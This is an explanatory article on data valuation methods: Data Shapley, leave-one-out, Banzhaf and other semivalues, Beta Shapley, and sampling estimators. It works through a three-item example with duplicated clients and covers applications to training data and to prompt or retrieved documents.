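# Valuing individual training or context items by their average contribution to random subsets (Data Shapley and related methods)

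## What does it mean to value one item by averaging over random subsets?

Data valuation is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to measure how much a single piece of data contributes to a system's performance. The piece may be a labelled photograph in a training set, a patient's medical record, or a document that a chatbot receives along with a question. The best-known method, Data Shapley, scores a piece by the average change in performance when it is added to a random selection of the other pieces.

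The averaging rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a gain that several players earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's share as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is any group of players who cooperate. Economists later applied the rule to private information and data markets, as *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) recounts, but they used simple models of data's worth, chosen so that the shares could be written as a formula. In 2019 two groups treated each contributor of data as a player and a trained model's measured performance as the joint gain. The papers were *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, by Jia, Dao and colleagues, and *What is your data worth?*, by Ghorbani and Zou.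 The conference version of the second paper is titled *Data Shapley* (2019), after the method.

Both groups were motivated by the question of how to pay people for their data. Jia and colleagues were building a "data market" with a large American hospital, where patients offered parts of their medical records and analysts paid to train models on them, so they needed a way to divide the money among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou start from the same question, but they do not propose paying people exactly their computed value, because that value leaves out privacy and a person's attachment to their own data. They think the method is more useful for the insight it gives into a dataset.

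Ghorbani and Zou use data values in two ways. First, low or negative values can help identify mislabelled examples, noisy images, or a whole source that does not fit the task. When they valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value. They suspect this is because age is the strongest predictor of the disease in the population as a whole, but the Nottingham patients who developed it did not differ significantly in age from those who did not. Second, high values can guide what data to collect next, such as which new patients to recruit. Researchers have since applied the method to the text that a language model reads before it answers. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) ranks prompts this way, and *DemoShapley* (2024) values the worked examples inside a prompt.

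### Items, subsets and utility

An item is whatever receives a score. It can be a single training example or something larger, like each health centre above with all its patients. A subset is any selection of the items, including none or all of them, so n items have 2ⁿ subsets.

A utility function assigns a number v(S) to every subset S. For training data, the usual choice is to train a model on S alone and measure its accuracy on a validation set, a set of examples kept out of training (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*). An item's value therefore depends on the dataset, the learning algorithm and the performance measure, as Ghorbani and Zou emphasize. For example, the same patient's record may matter more to a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) than to a neural network, and its value should change if the task changes from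 predicting whether someone will develop heart disease to predicting at what age.

Items can also be parts of a prompt, the text that a language model receives before it replies. An in-context example is a solved example, such as a film review labeled "positive", included in the prompt to show the model the task. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. For both kinds of item, the utility of a subset is the quality of the model's output when the prompt contains only that subset. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on retrieval, measures the usefulness of retrieved material by how much it improves the generated answer, for example by making it more correct.

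Computing v(S) for a subset of training data normally requires training a model on that subset. A subset of documents can be evaluated without retraining, by putting the documents in the prompt and asking for an answer, which takes one model call and perhaps another to grade the answer. An exact average requires v(S) for every subset. Six documents have 64 subsets, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives six as an example of a number for which the exact calculation is still feasible. Ghorbani and Zou use the example of a training set of 1,000 patients. The number of its subsets has 302 digits, and each subset would need its own training run, so methods that value training data this way either estimate the average from a sample of subsets or use a special model that permits a shortcut.

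The remaining definition is the one that does the work. The marginal contribution of item i to a subset S that does not contain it is the change in utility when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

An item's marginal contribution to a subset S can be negative, as when a wrongly labelled photograph makes a classifier worse. It also depends on S. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) centre their analysis on this dependence: a training point that is the only representative of some concept is valuable, but its marginal contribution drops sharply once S contains a near-duplicate.

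### Three items, two of them copies

Wang and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. It has three clients in federated learning, where several parties train one model together without pooling their data. The validation set draws equally on three sources. Clients A and B are treated as copies because each holds training data from the first two sources, while client C holds data from the third. The model correctly predicts the validation examples from every source it has trained on and gets the rest wrong.

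| Subset | Utility |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 |
| A and B | 2/3 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

Having both A and B is no better than having one of them. Either one together with C gives a perfect score.

The obvious way to value an item is by its leave-one-out value, the utility of the full set minus the utility of the set without that item. For A this is v(ABC) − v(BC) = 1 − 1 = 0, and B also gets zero. For C it is v(ABC) − v(AB) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Someone who deleted the items with a value of zero would remove both A and B, and the utility would drop from 1 to 1/3. This drop of 2/3 is the largest that removing any two items in the example can cause, yet neither A nor B gets any credit for it.

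Copied points quite generally have a leave-one-out value of zero. Bai and Zhi prove this for an idealised dataset made up of groups of interchangeable points, where one member of a group teaches the model as much as the whole group. If every group has at least two members, every point's leave-one-out value is exactly zero. Two demonstrations with actual classifiers gave similar results. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) valued the points of a small two-dimensional dataset for a classifier that labels a new point by a vote of its five nearest neighbours. Only three training points had non-zero leave-one-out values in the original dataset. When they duplicated the whole dataset, all the leave-one-out values became zero, but most of the non-zero scores from averaging over subsets stayed non-zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*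 (2026) uses a toy neural network and eight points in clusters. Removing any point that shared its cluster with another did not move the network's decision boundary, and only the single isolated point scored above zero.

These are toy examples, and exact duplication is the worst case, but the problem also arises without exact duplicates. Zhang and colleagues note that in a large training set, the effect of any one example, given all the rest, is often negligible. Ghorbani and Zou tested whether leave-one-out values could help an inspector find mislabelled examples in three datasets, each with its own model. The values worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but for the other two models they were about as good as inspecting the data at random.

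The leave-one-out value correctly measures what happens when one item is removed and all the others stay, and computing it for n items takes only n + 1 evaluations. In this example, removing A alone has no effect. It is a mistake to treat that result as A's share of the credit, or to add up several leave-one-out values to predict the effect of removing several items together.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

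Shapley's rule also measures A's contribution to other subsets of the items. Suppose we add the items one at a time in random order and credit each with its marginal contribution to the items already added. Three items can be added in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
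| B, C, A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C, A, B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An item's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. Whichever of the copies A and B comes first gets credit for the full 2/3, and the other gets none. A comes before B in exactly half of the orders, so each copy's value is half of 2/3, or 1/3. C adds 1/3 in every order, so its value is also 1/3. The credits in each row add up to 1, the utility of the full set, so the Shapley values do too. The three leave-one-out values added up to only 1/3.

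(The order of arrival is a device for the calculation. It has nothing to do with the order in which a model goes through its training data, or in which documents stand in a prompt.)

The same division holds in the idealised dataset of Bai and Zhi, where each point's Shapley value is the worth of its group divided by the number of points in the group. For A and B, this is 2/3 divided by 2, or 1/3 each. For a hundred copies, it would be 2/3 divided by 100, or 1/150 each, which is small but not zero. In the toy network in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, points in larger clusters likewise have lower Shapley values, and the isolated point has the highest. You therefore can't tell from a low Shapley value alone whether an item is useless or is useful but has many substitutes.

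Shapley's 1967 paper includes an economic example of such substitutes, a market in which some traders own a right-hand glove, others own a left-hand one, and only a complete pair has any value, one dollar. With two right gloves and one left glove, pure competition would drive the price of a right glove to zero because there is one too many. Leave-one-out likewise gives A and B zero value. The Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents and the left-glove owner about 67 cents. Each right-glove owner gets something because, in some orders of arrival, that owner completes the pair.

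### The same average, written over subsets

Listing orders becomes hopeless quickly, since n items have n! of them (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so ten items already have 3,628,800). Many orders are redundant, though. The credit that an item receives depends only on which items came before it, and not on how those items were arranged among themselves, nor on what came after. All orders with the same set S ahead of item i can go together. The members of S can stand in |S|! arrangements, where |S| is the number of items in S, and the n − |S| − 1 items that follow i can stand in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements. Dividing by the total number of orders gives the weight of S, and the Shapley value of item i becomes

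φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. For item A in the example there are four such subsets.

| Items ahead of A | Orders | Weight | Marginal contribution of A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 of 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| B | 1 of 6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 of 6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| B and C | 2 of 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

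The products add up to 3/9, or 1/3, which matches the value from the list of orders. C's marginal contribution to every subset is 1/3 and the weights sum to 1, so its value is also 1/3.

The Shapley weights correspond to a way of drawing random subsets. In a random ordering, an item is equally likely to take any position, so the number of items ahead of it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley value is therefore the item's average contribution to a subset drawn by picking a size at random from that range and then picking a random subset of that size from the other items. On average, A adds 2/3 to a subset of size 0, 1/3 to a subset of size 1 and nothing to the subset of size 2, and the mean of these three numbers is again 1/3. The leave-one-out value is only the last of the three. It measures an item's contribution when all the other items are already present, and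 a copy has nothing left to add at that point.

The Shapley value gives each subset size the same chance, but other weightings are possible. The Banzhaf value, for instance, counts every subset equally. Shapley justified his weights by proving that no other way of dividing the gain satisfies a short list of postulates about how it should be divided.

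## Why use the Shapley weights, and what changes with other weights?

Papers on data valuation usually list four axioms for the Shapley value: null item, symmetry, linearity and efficiency. Each is a condition on how a rule turns the utilities of subsets into values for items. According to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), the Shapley value is widely studied because it is the only rule that meets all four. The main argument for other weights is that data values don't need to meet the efficiency axiom.

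### The four axioms

The null item axiom gives a value of zero to an item that doesn't change the utility of any subset it joins. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) uses a slightly stronger version, in which an item that adds the same amount c to every subset has the value c. In the three-item example, C adds 1/3 to every subset, so any rule that satisfies this version must value C at 1/3.

Symmetry requires items i and j to have equal values if, for every subset that contains neither, adding i gives the same utility as adding j. A and B are such a pair. Similarly, if two hospitals submit the same record, both copies get the same value, regardless of which arrived first. But items with equal values are not always interchangeable, as Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* A and C both have a Shapley value of 1/3, but adding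 A to B gains nothing, while adding C to B gives a perfect score.

Linearity means that if a utility is the sum of two others, an item's value is the sum of its values under each. Ghorbani and Zou justify this by noting that a model's score on a test set is usually a sum over the test examples, so an item's value for the whole set should be the sum of its values for the separate examples. In the three-item example, A's value is 1/6 for the first validation source, 1/6 for the second and zero for the third, which adds up to 1/3.

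Efficiency requires the values of all items to add up to the utility of the full set. (The term comes from economics and doesn't refer to computing time.) Game theorists normally assume that the empty set has zero utility, but a classifier with no training data can still guess. Kwon and Zou therefore set the utility of the empty set to the performance of the best constant guess. The Shapley values then add up to the improvement over guessing, which is 40 percentage points if guessing gets 50% right and the trained model gets 90%.

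The Shapley axioms are conditions for a fair division. Tian and colleagues note that a score can meet them and still be a poor guide to which data to select.

### Why no other rule meets all four

*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives the full proof. It starts with a simple utility, which is 1 for any subset that contains every item in a chosen group D and 0 for any other subset. An item outside D never changes this utility, so its value is zero by the null item axiom. The items in D are interchangeable, so their values are equal by symmetry. The values add up to 1 by efficiency, so each item in D must have the value 1/|D|.

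Any utility function that starts from zero is a weighted sum of these all-or-nothing utilities, and there is only one way to write it as such a sum. Linearity then carries the result over from the simple cases to every case. For the three-item example the sum is

v = (2/3)·a + (2/3)·b + (1/3)·c − (2/3)·ab

where a is 1 if the subset contains A and 0 if it does not, and b and c work in the same way for B and C. The product ab is 1 only when both A and B are present, and its negative term removes the double counting of the two copies. A receives all of the 2/3 in its own term and half of the −2/3 that it shares with B, so its value is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. B's value is the same, and C receives the 1/3 in its own term.

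The argument needs efficiency, because no other condition in the list fixes the size of the equal shares inside D. The central proposition of the preprint by Ghorbani and Zou omits efficiency and states that the null item axiom, symmetry and linearity determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. The leave-one-out value is a counterexample. It meets all three conditions, but in the three-item example it gives 0, 0 and 1/3, which is not a multiple of the Shapley values 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

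### Do data values need to add up?

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency, the requirement that values sum to the total utility, is not essential in machine learning. People who use data values to find bad examples look only at the ranking, and multiplying every Shapley value by ten changes the total without changing the ranking. The requirement may also be neither sensible nor verifiable in practice. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, add that the utility is often not directly related to money. Tian and colleagues trace the axiom to situations in which the players can transfer the gain to one another, as they can with profits but not with validation accuracy.

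Economists had made a similar distinction decades earlier. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) regarded efficiency as a natural requirement for fair division, but dropped it because they were interested instead in a player's prospects in a particular role in a game.

Multiplying every Shapley value by ten changes the total but not the ranking, so the total is irrelevant to someone who only wants a ranking. But dropping efficiency also allows rules that rank the items differently, and preferring one of those rankings requires separate evidence.

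When the values divide a payment, the total matters a great deal. The Banzhaf value shows what can go wrong. It is the plain average of an item's marginal contributions to all subsets of the other items:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting. Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964. In a vote, a group's utility is 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it can't, so a voter's Banzhaf value is the share of possible groups of the other voters for which adding that voter changes the outcome.

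Suppose an analyst pays $1,200 for a model, and three people supplied identical copies of the only record it needs. A copy adds something only when neither of the others is present. Only one of the four subsets of the other two copies is empty, so each copy has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Each supplier gets $300, and $300 is left over. In the Shapley calculation, each copy comes first in a third of the orders, so each supplier gets $400 and the full $1,200 is paid out. With ten copies, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the ten suppliers together would receive about $23.

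The Banzhaf total can also be too large. If a model works as soon as it has any two of three records, each record makes the difference in two of the four subsets of the other records, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2. The three values add up to 3/2, and the analyst would owe $1,800 for a $1,200 model.

Scaling the Banzhaf values so that they add up to the payment breaks linearity. Suppose X, Y and Z, the three suppliers of identical records, also take part in a second $1,200 job that needs only some other information in X's file. If the analyst scales the values for each job separately, Y receives $400 from the first job and nothing from the second. If the analyst adds the jobs together before scaling, Y receives about $343. The Shapley value gives Y $400 either way.

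Some valuation rules deliberately give up linearity. Wang and Jia describe one, the least core, which Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia proposed for data in 2020. It divides the full utility among the items so that every group receives at least as much as it could achieve alone. Where this is impossible, it makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the three-item example, the least core happens to agree with the Shapley value and gives each item 1/3.

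### Semivalues

Someone who drops efficiency and keeps the other conditions arrives at the semivalues. Let Δₛ(i) be the average marginal contribution of item i to subsets of exactly s other items. A semivalue is a weighted average of these averages:

φ(i) = w₀·Δ₀(i) + w₁·Δ₁(i) + … + wₙ₋₁·Δₙ₋₁(i)

The same weights apply to every item, and they are nonnegative and add up to 1. Subsets of the same size get equal weight, so the only remaining choice is how much weight each size gets.

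Dubey and colleagues proved that semivalues are the only rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry, monotonicity, and a condition much like the stronger null item axiom. Monotonicity requires that no item have a negative value if adding items never lowers the utility, and this excludes negative weights. For example, if the utility is 1 for every subset with more than k items and 0 for the rest, an item makes a difference only when it joins exactly k others, so its value is wₖ, which therefore can't be negative. Only one semivalue, the Shapley value, is efficient. Kwon and Zou also note that two semivalues whose totals agree for every utility function must be identical, so specifying the total for every utility function also determines the weights.

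In the three-item example, these averages are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for A (and for B), and 1/3 at every size for C.

| Rule | Weight on size 0 | Weight on size 1 | Weight on size 2 | Value of A | Value of C | Total for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 0 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

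The Banzhaf weights follow from counting the four subsets of the two other items, of which one is empty, two have one member and one has two.

Putting more weight on small subsets ranks A above C, while leave-one-out ranks C above A. Each ranking suits a different decision. A person who can use only one item should choose A, which gives a utility of 2/3 alone, while C gives 1/3. A person who has all three and must delete one should keep C, because deleting A leaves the utility unchanged and deleting C lowers it by 1/3. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average over both situations, and here they give A and C equal value.

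Shapley and Banzhaf agree here partly by accident. If the utility is 1 when all k items in a group are present and 0 otherwise, each member has a Shapley value of 1/k and a Banzhaf value of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. These are equal for groups of one or two, and the only overlap in the example is between two items, A and B. The values first differ for groups of three (1/3 against 1/4), which is why the two rules gave different values to the three identical copies.

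Changing the weights can reverse the order of two items only if each contributes more than the other to some subsets. This follows from desirability, a property that Tian and colleagues list as holding for every semivalue: if item i contributes at least as much as item j to every subset of the other items, then i's value is at least as high as j's. A and C each contribute more than the other to some subsets, since A contributes more to an empty set and C contributes more once B is included.

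### The Beta Shapley family

Kwon and Zou proposed a family of semivalues with two adjustable positive parameters, α and β. These are easiest to understand through a sampling procedure that Dubey and colleagues used to describe semivalues in general. We draw a number t between 0 and 1, include each item other than i independently with probability t, and record the marginal contribution of item i to the resulting subset. The semivalue is the average of these contributions, and it depends on the distribution of t. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the average is the Shapley value. If t is always 1/2, every subset is equally likely and the average is the Banzhaf value. If t is always 1, all the other items are present and the average is the leave-one-out value.

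Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, parameterized so that t has mean β/(α + β). Raising α therefore moves weight to small subsets, and raising β moves it to large ones. Beta(1,1) gives the ordinary Shapley value, and Beta(1,β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows.

For a dataset of 200 points, Beta(16,1) adds a point to about 12 others on average, Beta(4,1) to about 40, and Beta(1,16) to about 187. For both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, the average is about 100. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size from 0 to 199, while the Banzhaf value puts almost all of its weight on sizes between about 80 and 120, because most subsets of a large set contain close to half of its points.

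In the three-item example, A contributes 2/3 if B is absent and nothing if B is present. B is absent with an average probability of α/(α + β), so A's value is 2/3 × α/(α + β). This is 32/51, or about 0.63, for Beta(16,1), and about 0.04 for Beta(1,16). C's value is 1/3 whatever α and β are, so A and C tie exactly when α equals β.

### When to weight small subsets, and when large ones

It makes sense to put the most weight on subsets close in size to the sets that will actually be used. If a system retrieves ten documents but has room for only three in the prompt, how much a document adds to two others is more relevant than how much it adds to the other nine together. For deciding whether to drop one source from the full training set, the leave-one-out value is appropriate.

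Kwon and Zou give a second reason to prefer small subsets, even when the final training set will be large. Under mild conditions, when the utility is a log-likelihood (a measure of how well the model's probabilities fit the data), the change in utility from adding an example shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the subset's size, so doubling the size divides the change by about four. In large subsets, the differences between good and bad points therefore become too small to distinguish from noise.

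Kwon and Zou took samples of 200 training points from several classification datasets, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and compared the average contributions of mislabelled and correct points at each subset size. The two groups were far apart at small sizes but indistinguishable beyond a size of about 150 in all four datasets they plotted.

They then tested how well the different weightings found the flipped labels, using logistic regression and repeating the test 50 times on each of 15 datasets. For each method, they split the values into a high and a low cluster and flagged every point at or below the low cluster's average. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flipped points that a method caught with the share of its flags that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

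| Weighting | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Subsets of one other point only | 0.442 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 |
| Shapley | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 |

Moving weight to small subsets improves results modestly, but moving it to large subsets makes them much worse. Putting all the weight on subsets of one point is slightly worse than Beta(16,1), because a model often can't be trained properly on so few examples.

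In the same paper, when Kwon and Zou started from a handful of points and added the highest-valued ones first, Beta(16,1) raised accuracy fastest. When they started from the full dataset and removed the lowest-valued points first, the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better than the rest. Their explanation is that removal starts with all the points present, so large subsets should matter, and the Shapley value still gives those subsets some weight.

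It is less clear how far the advantage of small subsets extends beyond simple models. Wang and Jia ran a similar search for flipped labels with neural networks instead of logistic regression, and flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the points. On the nine datasets for which they report Beta Shapley results, the ordinary Shapley value had a higher F1 score than Beta(16,1), which gives small subsets more weight, on seven. Two of those leads were only 0.01, but others were large, such as 0.44 against 0.26 on a dataset called Pol. Wang and Jia favour the Banzhaf value because it is robust to the randomness of neural network training. Kwon and Zou expected the best weights to depend on the task and the data, and left open how to find them.

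## How are the values estimated, and how many evaluations does it take?

Computing exact Shapley or Banzhaf values for n items requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets. For ten retrieved documents, that is 1,024 evaluations, so exact values are feasible with about a thousand model calls, but for twenty documents it is more than a million. The problem is #P-hard in general, as *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) points out, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method. A shortcut that works for every utility function is therefore unlikely to exist. In practice, people evaluate a sample of the subsets and accept some error.

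### Permutation sampling

The simplest method, permutation sampling, averages each item's credits over a random sample of the orders of arrival instead of all n! of them. Each order takes n evaluations, because the utility after one item joins is also the utility before the next one does. The empty set is evaluated only once for the whole procedure. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the results of many independent runs would centre on the true Shapley value. The credits in each order add up to the utility gained by the full set, so the estimated total is right even after one order, although the split between items may be badly wrong. In the three-item example, a single order gives C its exact value of 1/3 but gives A either 2/3 or 0, and A's average approaches 1/3 only as more orders are sampled.

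### Stopping each order early

A model trained on 900 of 1,000 examples usually performs about as well as one trained on all of them, so the last hundred steps of an order produce credits close to zero, even though they need the longest training runs. Ghorbani and Zou skip these steps in their truncated Monte Carlo method, which evaluates the full set once at the start. Before adding each item, the method compares the current utility with that of the full set. If the gap is below a chosen tolerance, it credits the remaining items with zero and starts the next order. They set the tolerance by redrawing the test set many times at random and measuring how much one model's score varies, since differences smaller than this variation are hard to tell from noise.

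Truncation introduces a bias that sampling more orders does not remove. In the three-item example, a tolerance of 0.3 causes no error. In the order A, C, B, for instance, the utility reaches 1 after two items, so skipping B correctly gives it zero. With a tolerance of 0.35, the program stops as soon as A or B is present, because 2/3 is within 0.35 of 1. C then gets credit only in the two orders where it comes first, and its estimate converges to 1/9 instead of 1/3, while A and B keep their correct values. If adding items never lowers the utility, truncation can only make values too low, and the total shortfall across all items stays below the tolerance. Truncation is most likely to undervalue items that add utility mainly to a nearly complete set, such as examples of a rare category.

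Ghorbani and Zou checked the method against exact values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, using logistic regression, and found correlations between 98.4% and 99.5%. They could not compute exact values for synthetic datasets of 100 and 1,000 points, so they compared estimates from the first 25% of each order with estimates from complete orders. The rank correlation was around 0.8. Evaluating only the first 25% cuts the number of training runs by three quarters and, if training time is proportional to the number of examples, cuts computing time to about a sixteenth.

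A fixed cut-off like this also changes which value the procedure estimates. Averaging only the credits from the first quarter of each order gives, up to a constant factor, a semivalue that weights the smallest quarter of subset sizes equally and gives the rest no weight. Like Beta Shapley, it weights subset sizes differently from the Shapley value, so it can rank items differently, and this may help find mislabelled points.

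### How many orders are enough?

A guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random numbers. Suppose each number lies in an interval of width w. The chance that the average of m of them misses the true mean by ε or more is then at most

2 exp(−2mε² / w²)

An item's credits in different orders are independent. If the utility is an accuracy between 0 and 1, each credit lies between −1 and 1, so w = 2 and the bound becomes 2 exp(−mε²/2). With n items, the chance that at least one estimate misses by ε is at most n times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk we are willing to accept, and solving for m gives

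m = (2/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

For 1,000 items, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 20,000 × ln(40,000), or about 212,000 orders. Each order takes 1,000 training runs, so the total is about 2.1 × 10⁸ runs, or almost seven years of computing at one second per run.

The number of items hardly affects the number of orders, since it appears only inside the logarithm, but the evaluations needed for each order grow in proportion to it. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Some published counts rest on other assumptions. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) takes the width as 1 when the utility is accuracy, which gives a quarter as many orders. This is safe only if adding an item never lowers the accuracy. Jia and colleagues bound the square root of the summed squared errors of all the items. Keeping this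 below 0.01 takes n times as many orders, so the number of evaluations grows as n² log n.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which an item might add 100 percentage points in half of the orders and subtract 100 in the rest. Real credits vary far less. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual credits divided by √m, so if an item's credits have a standard deviation of 0.01, 100 orders reduce the standard error to 0.001. That takes 100,000 training runs, about 2,000 times fewer than the guarantee requires, or 28 hours at one second per run.

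This calculation can fail when an item's contribution is usually zero but occasionally large. Suppose the data contains 500 copies of one record, and the first copy added raises accuracy by 0.5 while the others add nothing. Each copy comes first in 1 of every 500 orders on average, so its Shapley value is 0.001. In a sample of 100 random orders, a given copy has an 82% chance of never coming first. Its estimated value and standard error are then both zero, so the estimate looks exact even though it is wrong.

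A standard error of 0.001 may also be too large to be useful. If 1,000 items together improve accuracy by 40 percentage points, their average Shapley value is 0.0004, so the typical item's value is smaller than its standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001 would take 10,000 orders, or ten million training runs. Finding the few worst items needs much less precision than ranking everything, because two items whose values differ by more than twice the largest error will always come out in the right order. Even 1,000 orders can leave the estimates noisy. Wu and colleagues used that many to value points from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, with a simple classifier. When they repeated the calculation 50 times, they judged the spread of the results too large, relative to the values themselves, for use in a data market.

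Valuing groups of items instead of individual items reduces the number of training runs. Ghorbani and Zou divided 60,000 hospital records into 146 groups by gender, race and age. Adding the groups one at a time in a random order takes 146 training runs, compared with 60,000 for individual records, but the resulting values don't distinguish between patients in the same group.

### Using each evaluation for every item

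In permutation sampling, the utility of a subset helps to value at most two items, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. For the Banzhaf value, Wang and Jia devised an estimator in which every evaluation helps to value every item. It repeatedly samples a subset, including each item independently with probability 1/2, and evaluates it. An item's estimated value is the average utility of the sampled subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that do not. In the three-item example, the four subsets with A have an average utility of 5/6 and the four without it average 1/2, so A's Banzhaf value is 1/3.

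Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the two averages gives the same number as before, but of evaluations instead of orders. For 1,000 items, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 212,000 training runs are enough, compared with 212 million for permutation sampling. The exact number is slightly higher because the two groups of subsets are never exactly equal in size.

No sampling scheme lets us estimate every item's Shapley value from plain averages over the same random subsets. With three items A, B and C, the Shapley formula gives {A} a weight of 1/3 among the subsets that contain A and 1/6 among the subsets that lack B. For {A, C}, the weights are 1/6 and 1/3. In a plain average, a subset's weight in each group is its probability of being drawn divided by the total probability of the group. The ratio of the two weights is therefore the same for every subset that belongs to both groups,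 but the Shapley value requires a ratio of 2 for {A} and 1/2 for {A, C}.

The ratio is also constant if every item is present with some other fixed probability, such as 1/4, and the difference of averages then estimates a weighted version of the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia's conclusion that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that allows such an estimator is therefore slightly too strong.

For the Shapley value, Jia and colleagues had earlier proposed a less direct way to share evaluations, called group testing. It estimates the difference between the values of two items, i and j. The utility of a sampled subset counts positively if the subset contains i but not j, and negatively if it contains j but not i. With suitable probabilities for the subset sizes, the average converges to the true difference. The differences and the known total of all the values then determine each value. For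 a fixed total error, the number of evaluations grows as n(log n)², compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. A subset that contains both items or neither adds nothing to the estimate of their difference. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) gives a formula for how often this happens, which works out to about 87% of the sampled subsets for 1,000 items.

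Keeping separate averages for each subset size avoids this waste. An item's average marginal contribution to subsets of size s equals the average utility of the subsets of size s + 1 that contain it, minus the average utility of the subsets of size s that do not. The Shapley value is the mean of these differences over all sizes. For A in the three-item example, the differences are 2/3 − 0, 5/6 − 1/2 and 1 − 1, and their mean is 1/3. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, built an estimator on this identity, in which each sampled subset updates one average for every item. They prove that with T evaluations the variance of each estimate is at most of order log n / (T − n log n), while the corresponding bound for permutation sampling is of order n/T. Averages stored by size can also be used to estimate other semivalues. Li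 (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, estimates all of them from a single collection of evaluated subsets, so comparing the Shapley weights with Beta(16,1) does not require training the models twice.

Using the same evaluations to estimate every item's value adds noise. If the utility is additive, meaning each item always adds the same fixed amount, permutation sampling gives all the values exactly from a single order. The difference of averages does not, because the subsets with an item and those without it also differ in which other items they contain. When 1,000 items are all worth the same amount, 1,000 random subsets give each Banzhaf estimate a standard error as large as the value itself. Group testing has the same kind of noise. Wang and Jia report that several later studies, including their own, saw no clear advantage for it over permutation sampling, despite its better growth rate.

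The evidence for the Banzhaf estimator is more favourable. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Wang and Jia found that its ranking of the items stabilised much sooner than the rankings from permutation sampling and group testing. Their measure compares successive rankings from the same estimator, so it shows that the ranking has stopped changing but not that it is correct.

### Fitting a linear model to the utilities

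Regression can remove the noise that comes from the other items. It fits a linear surrogate, which predicts a subset's utility as a constant plus a fixed amount for each item present, and uses the fitted amounts as the scores. If the utility is additive, the fit recovers every item's amount exactly from about n + 1 subsets, provided that none of them is redundant.

If we fit the surrogate to all the subsets by ordinary least squares, with equal weight on each, its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Across all the subsets, the presence of one item is unrelated to the presence of any other, so an item's coefficient is the average utility with it minus the average utility without it. In the three-item example, the constant is 1/6 and each coefficient is 1/3. The surrogate predicts 7/6 for the full set instead of the true utility of 1 because a linear formula cannot express that B adds nothing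 once A is present. Fitting to a random sample of subsets gives estimates of the Banzhaf values.

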